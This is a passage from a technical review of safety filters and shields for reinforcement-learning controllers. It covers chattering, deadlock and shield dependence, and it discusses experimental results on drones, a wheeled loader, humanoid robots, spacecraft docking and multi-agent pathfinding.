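Infrequent updates have a similar effect. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that a filter based on control barrier functions typically certifies an action only for the instant it takes its measurement. The machine then holds that action until the next update, though the action may stop being safe before then.

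### Why chattering matters

Chattering wastes effort and can wear out a machine. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* that it can damage the actuators and transmission of their 23-tonne vehicle.

Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, 2023) explain that engineers may not have accounted for such rapid input changes when they measured their model's error. Chattering can then make the real error larger than the filter allows for, and this happens next to the constraint, where the safety margin is small.

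Earlier papers had described chattering only in words. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proposed four measures:

- the overall size of the corrections, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares,
- the number of steps with a correction above a chosen tolerance,
- the largest single correction,
- the rate of change of the executed actions over the whole run.

The change in the executed action from one step to the next measures chattering most directly. In the one-dimensional example without delay, this change is 0.2 at every step under the fallback shield and zero under projection.

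### Looking further ahead

A standard predictive safety filter plans many steps ahead to check safety, but it minimises only the first correction. It therefore tends to leave the agent alone until late and then correct it sharply. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' multi-step filter also counts later corrections:

1. It simulates the agent's policy on the model for M steps, which gives a proposal p_j for each step j.
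2. It searches for a safe plan, with actions u_j, that minimises Σ w_j‖p_j − u_j‖² over those M steps.
3. It executes the first action of the plan and starts again.

In the experiments, the weight w_j was 0.85 to the power j, so later corrections counted for less. Suppose the corrections over the next two steps must add up to 4. A one-step filter can choose 0 now and 4 next, because it ignores the size of the second correction. With M = 2, the best split is about 1.8 now and 2.2 next, because squaring penalizes one large correction more than two medium ones.

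They tested the filter on a Crazyflie drone that tried to fly back and forth, 1.5 metres to each side, while the constraint allowed only 0.75 metres. They ran five flights of 497 steps with each filter.

| Filter | Rate of change of inputs | Overall size of corrections | Largest correction | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| One-step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
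| One-step with smoothing | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Multi-step, M = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Multi-step, M = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Multi-step, M = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

With M = 10, the drone's average swing near the boundary shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The filter corrected more than twice as many steps as the one-step version, but its corrections were smaller. The smoothing method, which penalises every change in the executed action, intervened most often. In a separate simulation, it also altered rapid movements that were safe.

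A classical controller flew the drone, not a learned policy. In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also filtered PPO and SAC agents, which moved a cart back and forth while keeping a pole within 9.2 degrees of upright. Across these agents and a classical controller, the multi-step filter cut the rate of change of the inputs by up to 73 percent and the largest correction by up to 52 percent. The one-step filter chattered even though its model was almost exact, so model error was not the main cause. The team chose starting states in which the unfiltered controller broke at least five constraints, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

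Looking ahead increased the time needed to solve the filter's problem by about 7 percent with M = 2, 22 percent with M = 5 and 60 percent with M = 10. It also requires the filter to query the policy about future states, which is impossible when the controller is a person.

Roullier and colleagues found a more severe case with their wheeled loader. Its high-level policy had learned to follow a path but had no training on safety. In a simulated run with obstacles on the path, they compared one-step and multi-step filters with their enhanced version, which also penalises departures from the policy's planned positions. All three filters included the same penalty on rapid command changes.

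| Filter | Average rate of change of speed command | Average distance from reference | Closest approach to an obstacle | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 2.04 m/s² | 1.65 m (before chattering) | 0.17 m | Did not finish |
| Multi-step | 0.14 m/s² | 3.60 m | 1.59 m | 177 s |
| Enhanced | 0.23 m/s² | 1.49 m | 1.08 m | 137 s |

In simulation, the loader with the one-step filter began chattering in front of the first obstacle after 27 seconds and never got past it. The multi-step filter gave the smoothest commands, but the loader strayed far from its path. The enhanced filter brought the loader back toward its path with slightly less smooth commands. Roullier and colleagues tried only the enhanced filter on the real machine, where it kept the loader about half a metre from the walls of narrow corridors. They planned an update every 0.25 seconds, but the average was 0.28 seconds,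 and one took 0.59. The simulated comparison covers a single route, so the multi-step and enhanced filters could rank differently on other routes.

### Smoother filters

A filter can also avoid sudden corrections by slowing the agent down before it reaches the limit. In the one-dimensional example, a barrier filter might allow each step to cover at most half the remaining distance, so the agent can move from 0.9 to 0.95, 0.975 and so on toward 1.0. Compared with projection, the agent loses only 0.1 reward in total, while with the fallback shield it loses 0.05 at every step for as long as the cycle lasts.

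*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared a smooth barrier filter with one that switches to a fallback policy at the last moment. In the study, 83 people drove in a realistic racing simulator. The smooth filter gave them a greater sense of control and more comfort, and was at least as robust. Barrier filters usually protect only part of the maximal safe set, but according to the paper, an exact and smooth safety value function is a valid barrier for the whole set. However, the filter in the study used a learned approximation, which has no such guarantee.

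More caution can also lower task performance. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a filter that adds a correction to a robot hand's action instead of switching to a fallback. A single weight sets the strength of the correction. On the real hand, the filter reduced the number of dropped objects from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. They measured drops but not chattering, so the result is better evidence of how caution affects task performance than of how it affects smoothness.

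Barrier filters can themselves chatter. The barrier condition limits how fast an action reduces the safety margin, but in some states the action has no immediate effect on the margin. The condition then allows any action, and by the next update the filter may have to make a large correction. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated this with a drone that should not hit the floor. The controller constantly proposed 5 percent less thrust than the drone needed to hover. The executed thrust jumped between 14 percent below and 37 percent above the hover level, and the drone left the safe set. The filter also chattered and failed in a simulation with updates every millisecond, so faster updates alone may not solve the problem.

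They tried three remedies on the drone:

- Drawing the executed action towards a backup action where the barrier condition loses its effect reduced the chattering to between 0.16 percent below and 2 percent above hovering thrust. A poorly chosen backup could keep control forever.
- Rotating the safe set eliminated the chattering, but engineers have to check that the rotated set is still valid.
- Replacing the curved boundary with several flat ones also eliminated it, at the cost of a large part of the safe set. The drone briefly left the smaller set but stayed inside the original one.

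In *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) develop the third remedy further. They combine several barriers so that at least one still restricts the action, and derive how often the filter must update to guarantee safety between measurements.

Smoothing the measurements can remove chattering but make the agent unsafe. In one comparison in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), smoothing the signals before they reached the filter eliminated chattering, but no run stayed safe because the safety condition no longer depended on the action. When the smoothing was built into the filter, every run stayed safe in one version, but only 92 percent did in another, where a longer delay postponed braking. A low chattering score is therefore useful only alongside a safety score.

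### Giving the policy information about the shield

The agent can also learn to avoid corrections. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* tests how much information it needs to do so. A tracking policy makes a humanoid robot copy a reference motion, and a barrier filter keeps the robot's body away from obstacles that the reference does not account for. The fine-tuning method adds penalties and tells the policy how close the nearest constraint is, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes to the action would help. The policy also receives a short history of this information and of the filter's corrections.

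The table shows simulated results for one of two trackers, TWIST2, with the filter on during every test.

| Training | Time in violation | Typical correction (rad) | Command change per step (rad) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 0.86 | 0.21 | 4.1 cm |
| Behind the filter | 19.3% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 3.8 cm |
| Behind the filter, with penalties | 15.5% | 0.34 | 0.18 | 5.5 cm |
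| Behind the filter, with constraint details | 5.0% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3.5 cm |
| Behind the filter, with both | 1.7% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 4.3 cm |

Training behind the filter nearly halved the corrections but made the commands less smooth. Giving the policy information about the constraint helped more than penalties did and did not worsen tracking. In a separate test, the policy needed to know both the direction of a helpful change and the remaining margin, since either alone was no better than no information.

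The other tracker, SONIC, benefited much less. Its time in violation fell from 14.2 percent with filtering alone to 11.3 percent with the full method. Its tracking error rose from 7.1 cm after training without the filter to 13.1 cm with the full method, though most of that increase already appeared with filtering alone.

In tests on a real humanoid robot, the reference motion reached into a protected zone around a basketball. When the TWIST2 tracker was trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop 5 of 10 trials, compared with none with the full method. The SONIC tracker needed no emergency stops with either method. These trials compared only the full method with unfiltered training, so they do not show how much the constraint details contributed.

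### Whether a policy must know about its filter

Oh and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that a policy unaware of its filter may keep triggering overrides, and so has to be told about it. They prove that an agent can reach the best safe return without being told. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because "unaware" means something different in each. In the theorem, the agent needs no description of the filter, but it trains with the filter in place and experiences its effects. The drone's classical controller and the loader's policy were designed without the filter, so the theorem does not show how well they would work with it.

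The humanoid policies did train behind the filter, but without the constraint details as extra inputs, they could not observe the obstacles. A policy then receives the same inputs whether a ball lies just to the left or just to the right of the hand's path, although it should move the hand in opposite directions in the two cases. The theorem assumes that the policy can respond to the full state, which would include the ball's position. The constraint details supply part of this missing state. A policy that already observes the obstacles may gain much less from these details.

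Even an optimal policy may chatter, because the theorem concerns return, not smoothness. If the agent on the line earns 1 at every position from 0.9 to 1.0, cycling behind the fallback shield earns the same return as standing still. An engineer who wants smooth motion has to reward it or build it into the filter. The policy can move smoothly without having trained behind the filter. In the simulation in *Safety Filtering While Training*, a policy trained without the filter, but with a simple penalty for violations, gave nearly the smoothest inputs of all once the filter was added.

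Some ways to reduce chattering break the theorem's assumption that the executed action depends only on the current state and the proposed action. A filter that penalises changes from the last command also depends on that command, which the engineer can fix by including the command in the agent's state. A multi-step filter depends on what the policy would propose later, so its corrections change as the policy learns. *Safety Filtering While Training* avoids this by training with a one-step filter (M = 1) and testing with a two-step filter (M = 2), but the agent then has to work with a slightly different filter from the one it trained with.

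## How agents get stuck behind a shield

In Roullier and colleagues' simulation, the wheeled loader with the one-step filter never hit the first obstacle on its path, but it never got past it either. A shielded agent can therefore be perfectly safe and still fail at its task. Engineers call this deadlock, and it takes three forms:

- The shield allows no action at all.
- The shield allows some actions, but the agent comes to rest before it reaches its goal.
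- The agent keeps moving but repeats the same safe loop, as the chattering loader did.

### When the shield allows nothing

A shield that uses the maximal safe set always has an action to allow, but many working shields lack this property.

Suppose a delivery robot can drop off a kerb into a yard whose only exits lead onto a busy road. A shield that checks only whether the next step ends on the road lets the robot into the yard and then blocks every exit. The robot then waits forever or, if it can't wait, has no action that the shield allows. A shield that looked further ahead would keep the robot out of the yard if it couldn't wait there, but would still let it in if it could, because waiting there is safe.

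Agents can get stuck because the rule only lists states to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses reach-avoid shields, which allow an action only if, wherever it may lead, some policy can still avoid every bad state and reach a goal state with probability 1. In the example, such a shield would block the drop off the kerb.

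A reach-avoid shield keeps the goal reachable but cannot make the agent go there. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent eventually arrives if its policy is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. A policy that gives every allowed action a positive probability is fair. However, the theorem doesn't limit how many steps the agent may need. If the agent chooses the only useful exit with probability 0.001, it needs 1,000 attempts on average.

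This protection also requires a more accurate model. An avoid-only shield's model may include transitions that never happen, since these only make the shield more cautious. A reach-avoid shield's model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, because the shield might otherwise rely on one that can't, such as the opening of a gate that always stays shut. The model doesn't need the transitions' probabilities.

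A fixed limit on risk can also block every action. If three actions had a 10, 12 and 40 percent chance of breaking a rule, a 5 percent limit would block all of them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) instead sets the limit relative to the safest action, so that action is always allowed. In this example, a shield that allows any action within 5 percentage points of the lowest risk would let the agent choose between the first two.

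A relative limit prevents deadlock, but the agent in this example still takes a risk of at least 10 percent. The shield of Könighofer and colleagues also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the agent can reach states where every action is dangerous. They recommend looking ahead by more steps than there are between one decision and the next. The agent must also be able to wait for the shield's risk estimates, because the computing time is not guaranteed.

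Filters based on control barrier functions can also reach states where no available action satisfies the constraint. The usual remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter relax the constraint but penalizes it for doing so. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that this turns strict safety into a penalty that engineers have to tune and monitor. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) restore the guarantee by proving an upper bound on the slack and enlarging the safety margin to compensate. A heavier penalty cannot remove the part of the slack that comes from the robots' limited braking.

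### A robot facing a round obstacle

An agent can also get stuck while the shield still allows many actions. Suppose a robot directly controls its velocity. A round obstacle of radius 1 metre has its centre at the origin, and the goal is at (3, 0). The robot is at (−1, 0), touching the obstacle on the side away from the goal. Its policy drives straight at the goal at a speed equal to the remaining distance, so it proposes the velocity (4, 0).

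The barrier function b = x² + y² − 1 is zero at the robot's position, so the filter must not let it fall. With velocity (u₁, u₂), b changes at the rate 2(xu₁ + yu₂), which is −2u₁ at (−1, 0). The filter therefore allows only velocities with u₁ ≤ 0, and the closest of these to the proposed (4, 0) is (0, 0). The robot stops, and because it stays in the same state, it keeps proposing the same velocity and never moves again.

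*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses such resting points for controllers that would reach the goal from anywhere if there were no obstacle. For a robot like this one, they occur exactly where the proposed velocity points into the obstacle at a right angle to its edge. They do not depend on the choice of barrier function or on how early the filter slows the robot, so tuning the filter does not remove them. Under the paper's assumptions, a single bounded obstacle in the plane always creates at least one.

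### When a resting point becomes a trap

A resting point does little harm if the robot has to hit it exactly. The one in the example is unstable, so a robot gets stuck there only if it approaches exactly along the line. If the robot touches the obstacle at a small angle φ away from (−1, 0), the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle and leaves the part along its edge, which carries the robot away from the resting point at a speed of 3 sin φ. A robot that starts 1 centimetre off the line slides a quarter of the way round the obstacle in about 1.8 seconds and then continues to the goal.

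A different policy can make the same resting point stable. Suppose the policy corrects sideways errors more strongly and proposes (3 − x, −ky). Near (−1, 0), the forward part of the proposal pushes the robot along the edge away from the point at a rate of 4φ, while the sideways correction pulls it back at a rate of kφ. If k is greater than 4, the robot returns to the point. With k = 6, it gets stuck from anywhere on the edge within about 53 degrees of the point.

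Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, derive a general condition. Their controller handles the goal and the obstacle in one optimisation problem. It tries to reduce a function V, which is lowest at the goal, while a barrier function h stays at zero or above. At a resting point on the boundary, the slopes of the two functions line up, so ∇V = c∇h for some number c. For a robot that controls its velocity directly, the point is stable if

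H_V − cH_h is positive definite,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives, which measure curvature. The proof needs this only for directions along the boundary. In the example, V = ½(x − 3)² + ½ky² and h = ½(x² + y² − 1), which gives c = 4. Along the boundary, the condition becomes k − 4 > 0, the same threshold as before.

In their own simulation, the obstacle had a radius of 1.5 and V was six times as steep in one direction as in the other. Even a robot that started far from the obstacle ended up at the resting point. They fix this by rotating V as the robot approaches, so that the two slopes never line up. They prove that this leaves no resting points on the boundary of a convex obstacle, and every simulated robot reached the goal. This is consistent with the result of Mestres and colleagues because the rotation acts as a memory, so the robot's velocity no longer depends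 on its position alone.

The obstacle's shape matters as well. In an example from Mestres and colleagues, a robot that drives straight at the goal comes to rest in the dent of a peanut-shaped obstacle. They also construct a system in which every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal has a stable resting point away from it. Their argument doesn't cover nonlinear controllers, such as neural networks, which might avoid this problem.

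### What learning can change

Because of action aliasing, pushing harder toward the obstacle does not help the robot at (−1, 0). The shield also changes a proposal of (8, 0) to (0, 0). But the projection keeps the sideways component, so (4, 1) becomes (0, 1). An agent can discover this by exploring, and if its reward favours reaching the goal, it can learn to drive around the obstacle.

How easily the agent learns depends on the reward and the obstacle. Suppose the reward for each step is the reduction in the agent's distance to the goal. Sliding along the round obstacle always brings the agent closer, but sliding 0.1 metres from the resting point gives a reward of only about 0.004.

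A flat wall is harder to get around. If the obstacle is a thin wall 2 metres wide, with the robot at its middle and 4 metres from the goal, each end of the wall is about 4.12 metres from the goal, so the agent has to lose reward before it can gain any. If it moves 0.1 metres per step, the whole detour has a discounted value of about 0.28 with γ = 0.9, but −0.007 with γ = 0.5. Standing still earns 0, so the more short-sighted agent gets more value by staying at the wall. Exploration is also slower, because an agent that moves left or right at random needs 100 steps on average to reach one of the ends.

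*CBF-RL* (2025) trains agents among round obstacles and compares four setups: a barrier filter, a safety term in the reward, both, and neither. The agents trained with the filter, with or without the safety term, learned quickly and stayed safe throughout training. The agent trained with only the filter performed well as long as the filter stayed on. This supports the idea that training behind a filter can teach an agent to find a way past obstacles, though round ones are the easy case.

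### Robots that block one another

Other robots are obstacles too, and they may be waiting for the agent to move first. Most experiments on this problem use multi-agent path finding, in which many agents share a grid. At each step, every agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell, and the task ends when all have reached their goals.

*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that have to swap places through a corridor one cell wide. At the critical moment, one should go and the other should wait, but it doesn't matter which. An agent that has learned both solutions equally well goes with probability 0.5. If two such agents choose independently, they collide a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time. A shield that freezes colliding agents makes them wait in those cases too, so they make no progress in half of all attempts.

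If the agents randomly choose a new action at each step, they have a 3 percent chance of still being stuck after five attempts. But if both always pick their most likely action and that action is to go, the shield keeps them stuck forever. Randomness in a trained policy can therefore prevent deadlock, even if it looks like a flaw.

Vyaltsev and colleagues instead let neighbouring agents exchange and revise their intentions before they act. In the corridor test, the agents chose a valid pair of actions 94.8 percent of the time after 4 rounds of communication and 99.9 percent after 12, compared with about 50 percent for three earlier methods. The policy learns first by imitating an expert and then by reinforcement learning, with a team reward for arriving early and a form of intervention penalty for each blocked move.

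Another remedy is to change what the shield does in a conflict. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, point out that freezing two agents can also block those behind them. Their shield, CS-PIBT, uses each agent's whole ranking of actions:

1. The agent with the highest priority tries its preferred action.
2. If another agent occupies that cell, the occupant inherits the priority and has to find a move of its own.
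3. If the occupant cannot move, the first agent tries its next choice.

The shield worked better when it sampled each agent's action ranking from the policy's probabilities than when it always put the most likely action first. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) combined CS-PIBT with a simple imitation-learned policy and solved some tasks in which agents filled over 40 percent of the free space. The previous limit for learned policies was about 10 percent. According to *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), several recent systems use CS-PIBT.

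CS-PIBT resolves only the next step, so the agents can still return to an earlier arrangement and repeat themselves. Vyaltsev and colleagues add a rule that checks whether the next arrangement has occurred before. If it has, the rule temporarily forbids one of the actions responsible, and CS-PIBT looks for another solution. With the shield and this rule, their best policy solved 1,598 of 1,600 benchmark tasks with up to 8,000 agents, after they excluded one maze on which every method failed. The rule needs the positions of all agents, so the complete system is not decentralised.

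Such results do not show how much the policy learned. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) found that turning on the CS-PIBT shield often improved success but changed which learned policy performed best. It warns that comparisons can mislead unless they separate the policy's contribution from the shield's.

For robots that move continuously, one way to prevent deadlock is to decide in advance which robot gives way. Two identical robots that meet head-on are in the same position as the robot facing the round obstacle, since each proposes to drive straight into the other. Rostomyan and colleagues specify how strongly each robot yields to each of the others, and derive conditions on these preferences and on the robots' original controller that rule out deadlock. Other methods respond only after a deadlock occurs. The controller in *Reachability Barrier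 Networks* (2025) switches from its goal-seeking policy to a separate escape policy, whose actions still pass through the filter. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) also detects deadlock first, but uses a single controller for the task, collision avoidance and escape.

### Safe loops

An agent stuck in a loop is harder to detect than one that has stopped, because it keeps moving. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional system that circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle, whatever barrier function describes the ball. In two dimensions, such loops can't occur if the filter intervenes late enough.

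In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among unknown obstacles. They trained it with PPO and added the shield only after training. One shield prevented collisions. Another also had a loop rule, which forbade the robot to repeat a recent action in nearly the same position. A third added a search for the safe action whose turn was closest to that of the proposed action. They also tested a trained agent without its distance sensor, to see how the shield handled a dangerous policy. The table shows how often the robot reached the target, averaged over five sets of 100 runs.

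| Agent | No shield | Collision shield | With loop rule | With loop rule and closest turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Partly trained | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Without distance sensor | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |

Without a shield, the agent that lacked the sensor crashed in 78 percent of runs. The collision shield prevented every crash, but 60 percent of runs timed out with the robot moving back and forth. The loop rule helped somewhat, and choosing the closest safe turn helped more. For the trained agents, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

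Preventing crashes does not always lead to deadlock. In a second environment, four agents that had not been trained to avoid collisions had to cross to opposite sides of an open area. The shield eliminated collisions and raised the success rates of four models from 53–66 percent to 93–97 percent.

The loop rule can also cause deadlock, where no action remains. The shield sorts actions into groups to compare them, and with few groups and a long memory it soon forbids every action. With a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of actions in 336 of 500 test episodes under the coarsest grouping and in none under the finest. But Kim and colleagues found through a formal check that even the version with the finest grouping could run out in situations the test episodes had not included. They therefore ran the check before deployment and used only settings that passed.

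## What happens when the shield is removed

Engineers may want to train an agent behind a shield and later run it without one. The shield may be too slow for the real machine, require information that only a simulator can supply, or block actions that are actually safe. Carr and colleagues add that formally checking the trained network may be simpler if the check doesn't have to include the shield. Whether removing the shield works depends on what the agent learned while shielded.

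### Testing for shield dependence

Shield dependence means that a trained policy needs the shield to act safely or succeed at its task. To test for it, an engineer freezes the policy and runs it with the shield on and then off. If safety or success falls without the shield, the policy depends on it.

In the speed example, a policy that proposes a speed of 1 passes this test and one that proposes 2 fails it, although both drive at 1 with the projecting shield on. Switching off the shield changes nothing in runs where it never intervenes. Haroon and colleagues penalized their SAC agents for overrides, and the agents had an override rate of 0 percent after training.

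An agent can fail the test for reasons other than the shield. If crashes carry no penalty, an agent trained without a shield learns to propose 1.5 and crashes too. To isolate the effect of shielded training, an engineer has to compare the agent with one trained the same way but without a shield, and test both unshielded. The agent trained with a shield can do much worse once the shield is removed and still do better than the other agent.

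### Docking a spacecraft without the filter

The largest experiment on shield dependence is in Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues' *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. They removed the filter only for evaluation and ran each trained policy 100 times.

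One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest, 100 to 150 metres from another craft, and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counted as a crash. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

The four filters combined two design choices, how to determine what is safe and how to correct an unsafe action. Explicit filters use a safe set that engineers defined beforehand, while implicit filters simulate a backup controller, as in model predictive shielding. Simplex filters replace an unsafe action with the backup controller's action. Active set invariance filters (ASIF) project the action instead, making the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition.

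Hamilton and colleagues also compared five training methods. Two used no filter, and one of these added a penalty for breaking the speed limit. The other three used a filter and stored the proposed action, the proposed action with an intervention penalty, or the executed action. The table shows the results for PPO in two-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit per run, filter off |
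|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Filter, proposal stored | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter, proposal with penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, executed action stored | 2% | 0% | 90 |

The agents that trained with the filter and no penalty depended on it, since their success rate fell from 92 to 34 percent without it. Hamilton and colleagues state that only agents that train with a filter can develop this kind of dependence. But the success rate of agents that trained with neither a filter nor a penalty fell by a similar proportion, from 73 to 27 percent. Neither group had a reason to obey the speed limit, because their training reward did not include it and discounting favours a fast approach. Without the filter, the agents that had trained with it docked slightly more often than those that hadn't.

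The filter's effect on learning is much clearer among the penalised agents. On their own, those trained without the filter docked in 93 percent of runs, compared with 46 percent for those trained with it. The unfiltered agents could speed and be penalised for it, while the filter prevented much of that experience. The intervention penalty was also only 0.001 per step, so 100 overrides subtracted 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger penalty for future work. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, only the heavier penalties brought the returns with and without the filter close together.

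In some tasks, agents did not come to depend on the filter. On the pendulum, PPO agents that stored their proposals earned about 988 out of 1,000 with or without the filter, whether or not they had been penalised. The pendulum's reward is highest when it stands upright and still, so agents learn to stay away from the limit by maximising reward. In three-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter, penalised agents docked in 89 percent of runs with the filter and 92 percent without it. The success rate of unpenalised agents fell only slightly without the filter, from 50 to 44 percent, but they failed about half the time even with it.

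Storing the executed action made PPO agents depend on the filter even on the pendulum. With the filter, which overrode them about 28 times in 200 steps, they earned a reward of 851. Without it, they earned 307 and lasted only 65 steps on average. SAC agents trained on the same kind of data earned no less when the filter was removed. This difference is consistent with on-policy algorithms getting a biased gradient from executed actions.

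### Filters, algorithms and random seeds

In two-dimensional docking, the type of filter used in training greatly affected how well PPO agents performed once it was removed. The table shows the share of runs in which agents that stored their proposed actions docked.

| Filter used in training | No penalty: on | No penalty: off | With penalty: on | With penalty: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
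| Implicit simplex | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Explicit ASIF | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Implicit ASIF | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter. They suggest that simplex filters intervene only at the last moment, so the agent explores more freely and collects more varied data, while ASIF filters correct it earlier and more often. They did not test this explanation separately.

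Success rates alone can hide unsafe behaviour. Agents trained with the explicit simplex filter but no penalty docked almost as often when the filter was off, but they broke the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Those trained with the same filter and a penalty broke it on about one step per run. Agents trained with a penalty and either of the two ASIF filters still docked in more than three quarters of runs without the filter, but they were over the limit for more than 150 steps.

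The on-off test also depends on the filter letting the agent do its task, and the implicit ASIF filter mostly prevented three-dimensional docking. Agents trained without a filter but with a violation penalty docked in 80 percent of runs without the filter and in 3 percent with it.

According to Hamilton and colleagues, dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. This comparison is weak because the SAC agents hardly ever docked, with or without a filter, and the reward had been designed with PPO in mind. Removing the filter affected only the SAC agents' returns. In two dimensions, the average return of SAC agents trained with the implicit simplex filter and no penalty fell from 0.5 to −49 when the filter was off. But the average return of SAC agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also fell, from 0.4 to −37.

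Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that dependence is partly a matter of chance, because the same training method produced it with some random seeds but not others. They cite the wider spread of results without the filter. The spread in success rates is uninformative, because any mix of successes and failures that averages 34 percent has a standard deviation of 47 points. The returns are better evidence. In the two-dimensional task with no penalty, the standard deviation of returns rose from 0.4 with the filter to 15 without it, although differences between runs of the same agent could also have contributed to the increase.

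They recommend training with a simple violation penalty and no filter, unless training itself has to be safe, in which case they recommend a filter with an intervention penalty.

### Telling the agent which actions are unsafe

An ordinary intervention penalty informs the agent only about the unsafe actions it proposes. In experiments from December 2022, Könighofer and colleagues tested an "informed shield" that penalizes every action it blocks, including those the agent would not have chosen. The agent receives a reward of −100 for each blocked action whenever it reaches a state in which the shield blocks some actions.

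The experiment used a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake moves through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all its own apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. While the agent's snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each exit from the next crossing, looking 15 moves ahead.

Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps under four conditions: no shield, an ordinary shield that blocked any action with a collision risk above 1 percent, and two informed shields, one with a limit of 1 percent and one with a limit of 50 percent. They kept the shields on throughout training. Every 10,000 steps, they paused training and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield.

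The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training with a reward that encouraged it to cut off its opponent. All the shielded test games used the 1 percent limit.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

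The agent trained behind the ordinary shield won 208 fewer games when the shield was off, so it clearly depended on the shield. It also won 172 fewer unshielded games than the agent that had never had a shield. Feedback about blocked actions closed almost half of that gap when the limit was 1 percent. With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well, and the differences could be due to chance. The agents trained behind a shield earned more reward during training, but their final policies were not clearly better with or without the shield.

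The results were similar under a more cautious reward, which favoured eating apples and gave nothing for cutting off the other snake. When the agents were tested without a shield, the one trained without a shield again had the fewest collisions. Training with the informed shield at the 1 percent limit led to substantially fewer collisions than training with the ordinary shield, but training at the 50 percent limit did not. An agent learns little about moderately dangerous actions from a shield that blocks only very dangerous ones.

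Könighofer and colleagues offer a possible reason why the informed agents still did worse than the unshielded one. The informed shield penalises a choice at a crossing that might lead to a crash several moves later. An unshielded agent is penalised when it crashes, which may make the danger easier to learn. Another possible reason is that shielded agents get less practice at escaping. An agent that enters a corridor with a 5 percent risk can usually still get out, but the agent behind the 1 percent shield has less experience of doing so. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and Könighofer and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs.

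They had found a larger benefit from shielded training with a much simpler Q-learning agent. In 100 games played with the shield, the agent trained with it won 96, while the one trained without it won 54. This agent's only input was its distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake. The deep Q-learning agents could learn this from experience, which may be why they gained less from shielded training.

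### Taking away a mask

As in the masked softmax example, an agent that loses its mask chooses according to whatever scores the blocked actions happen to have.

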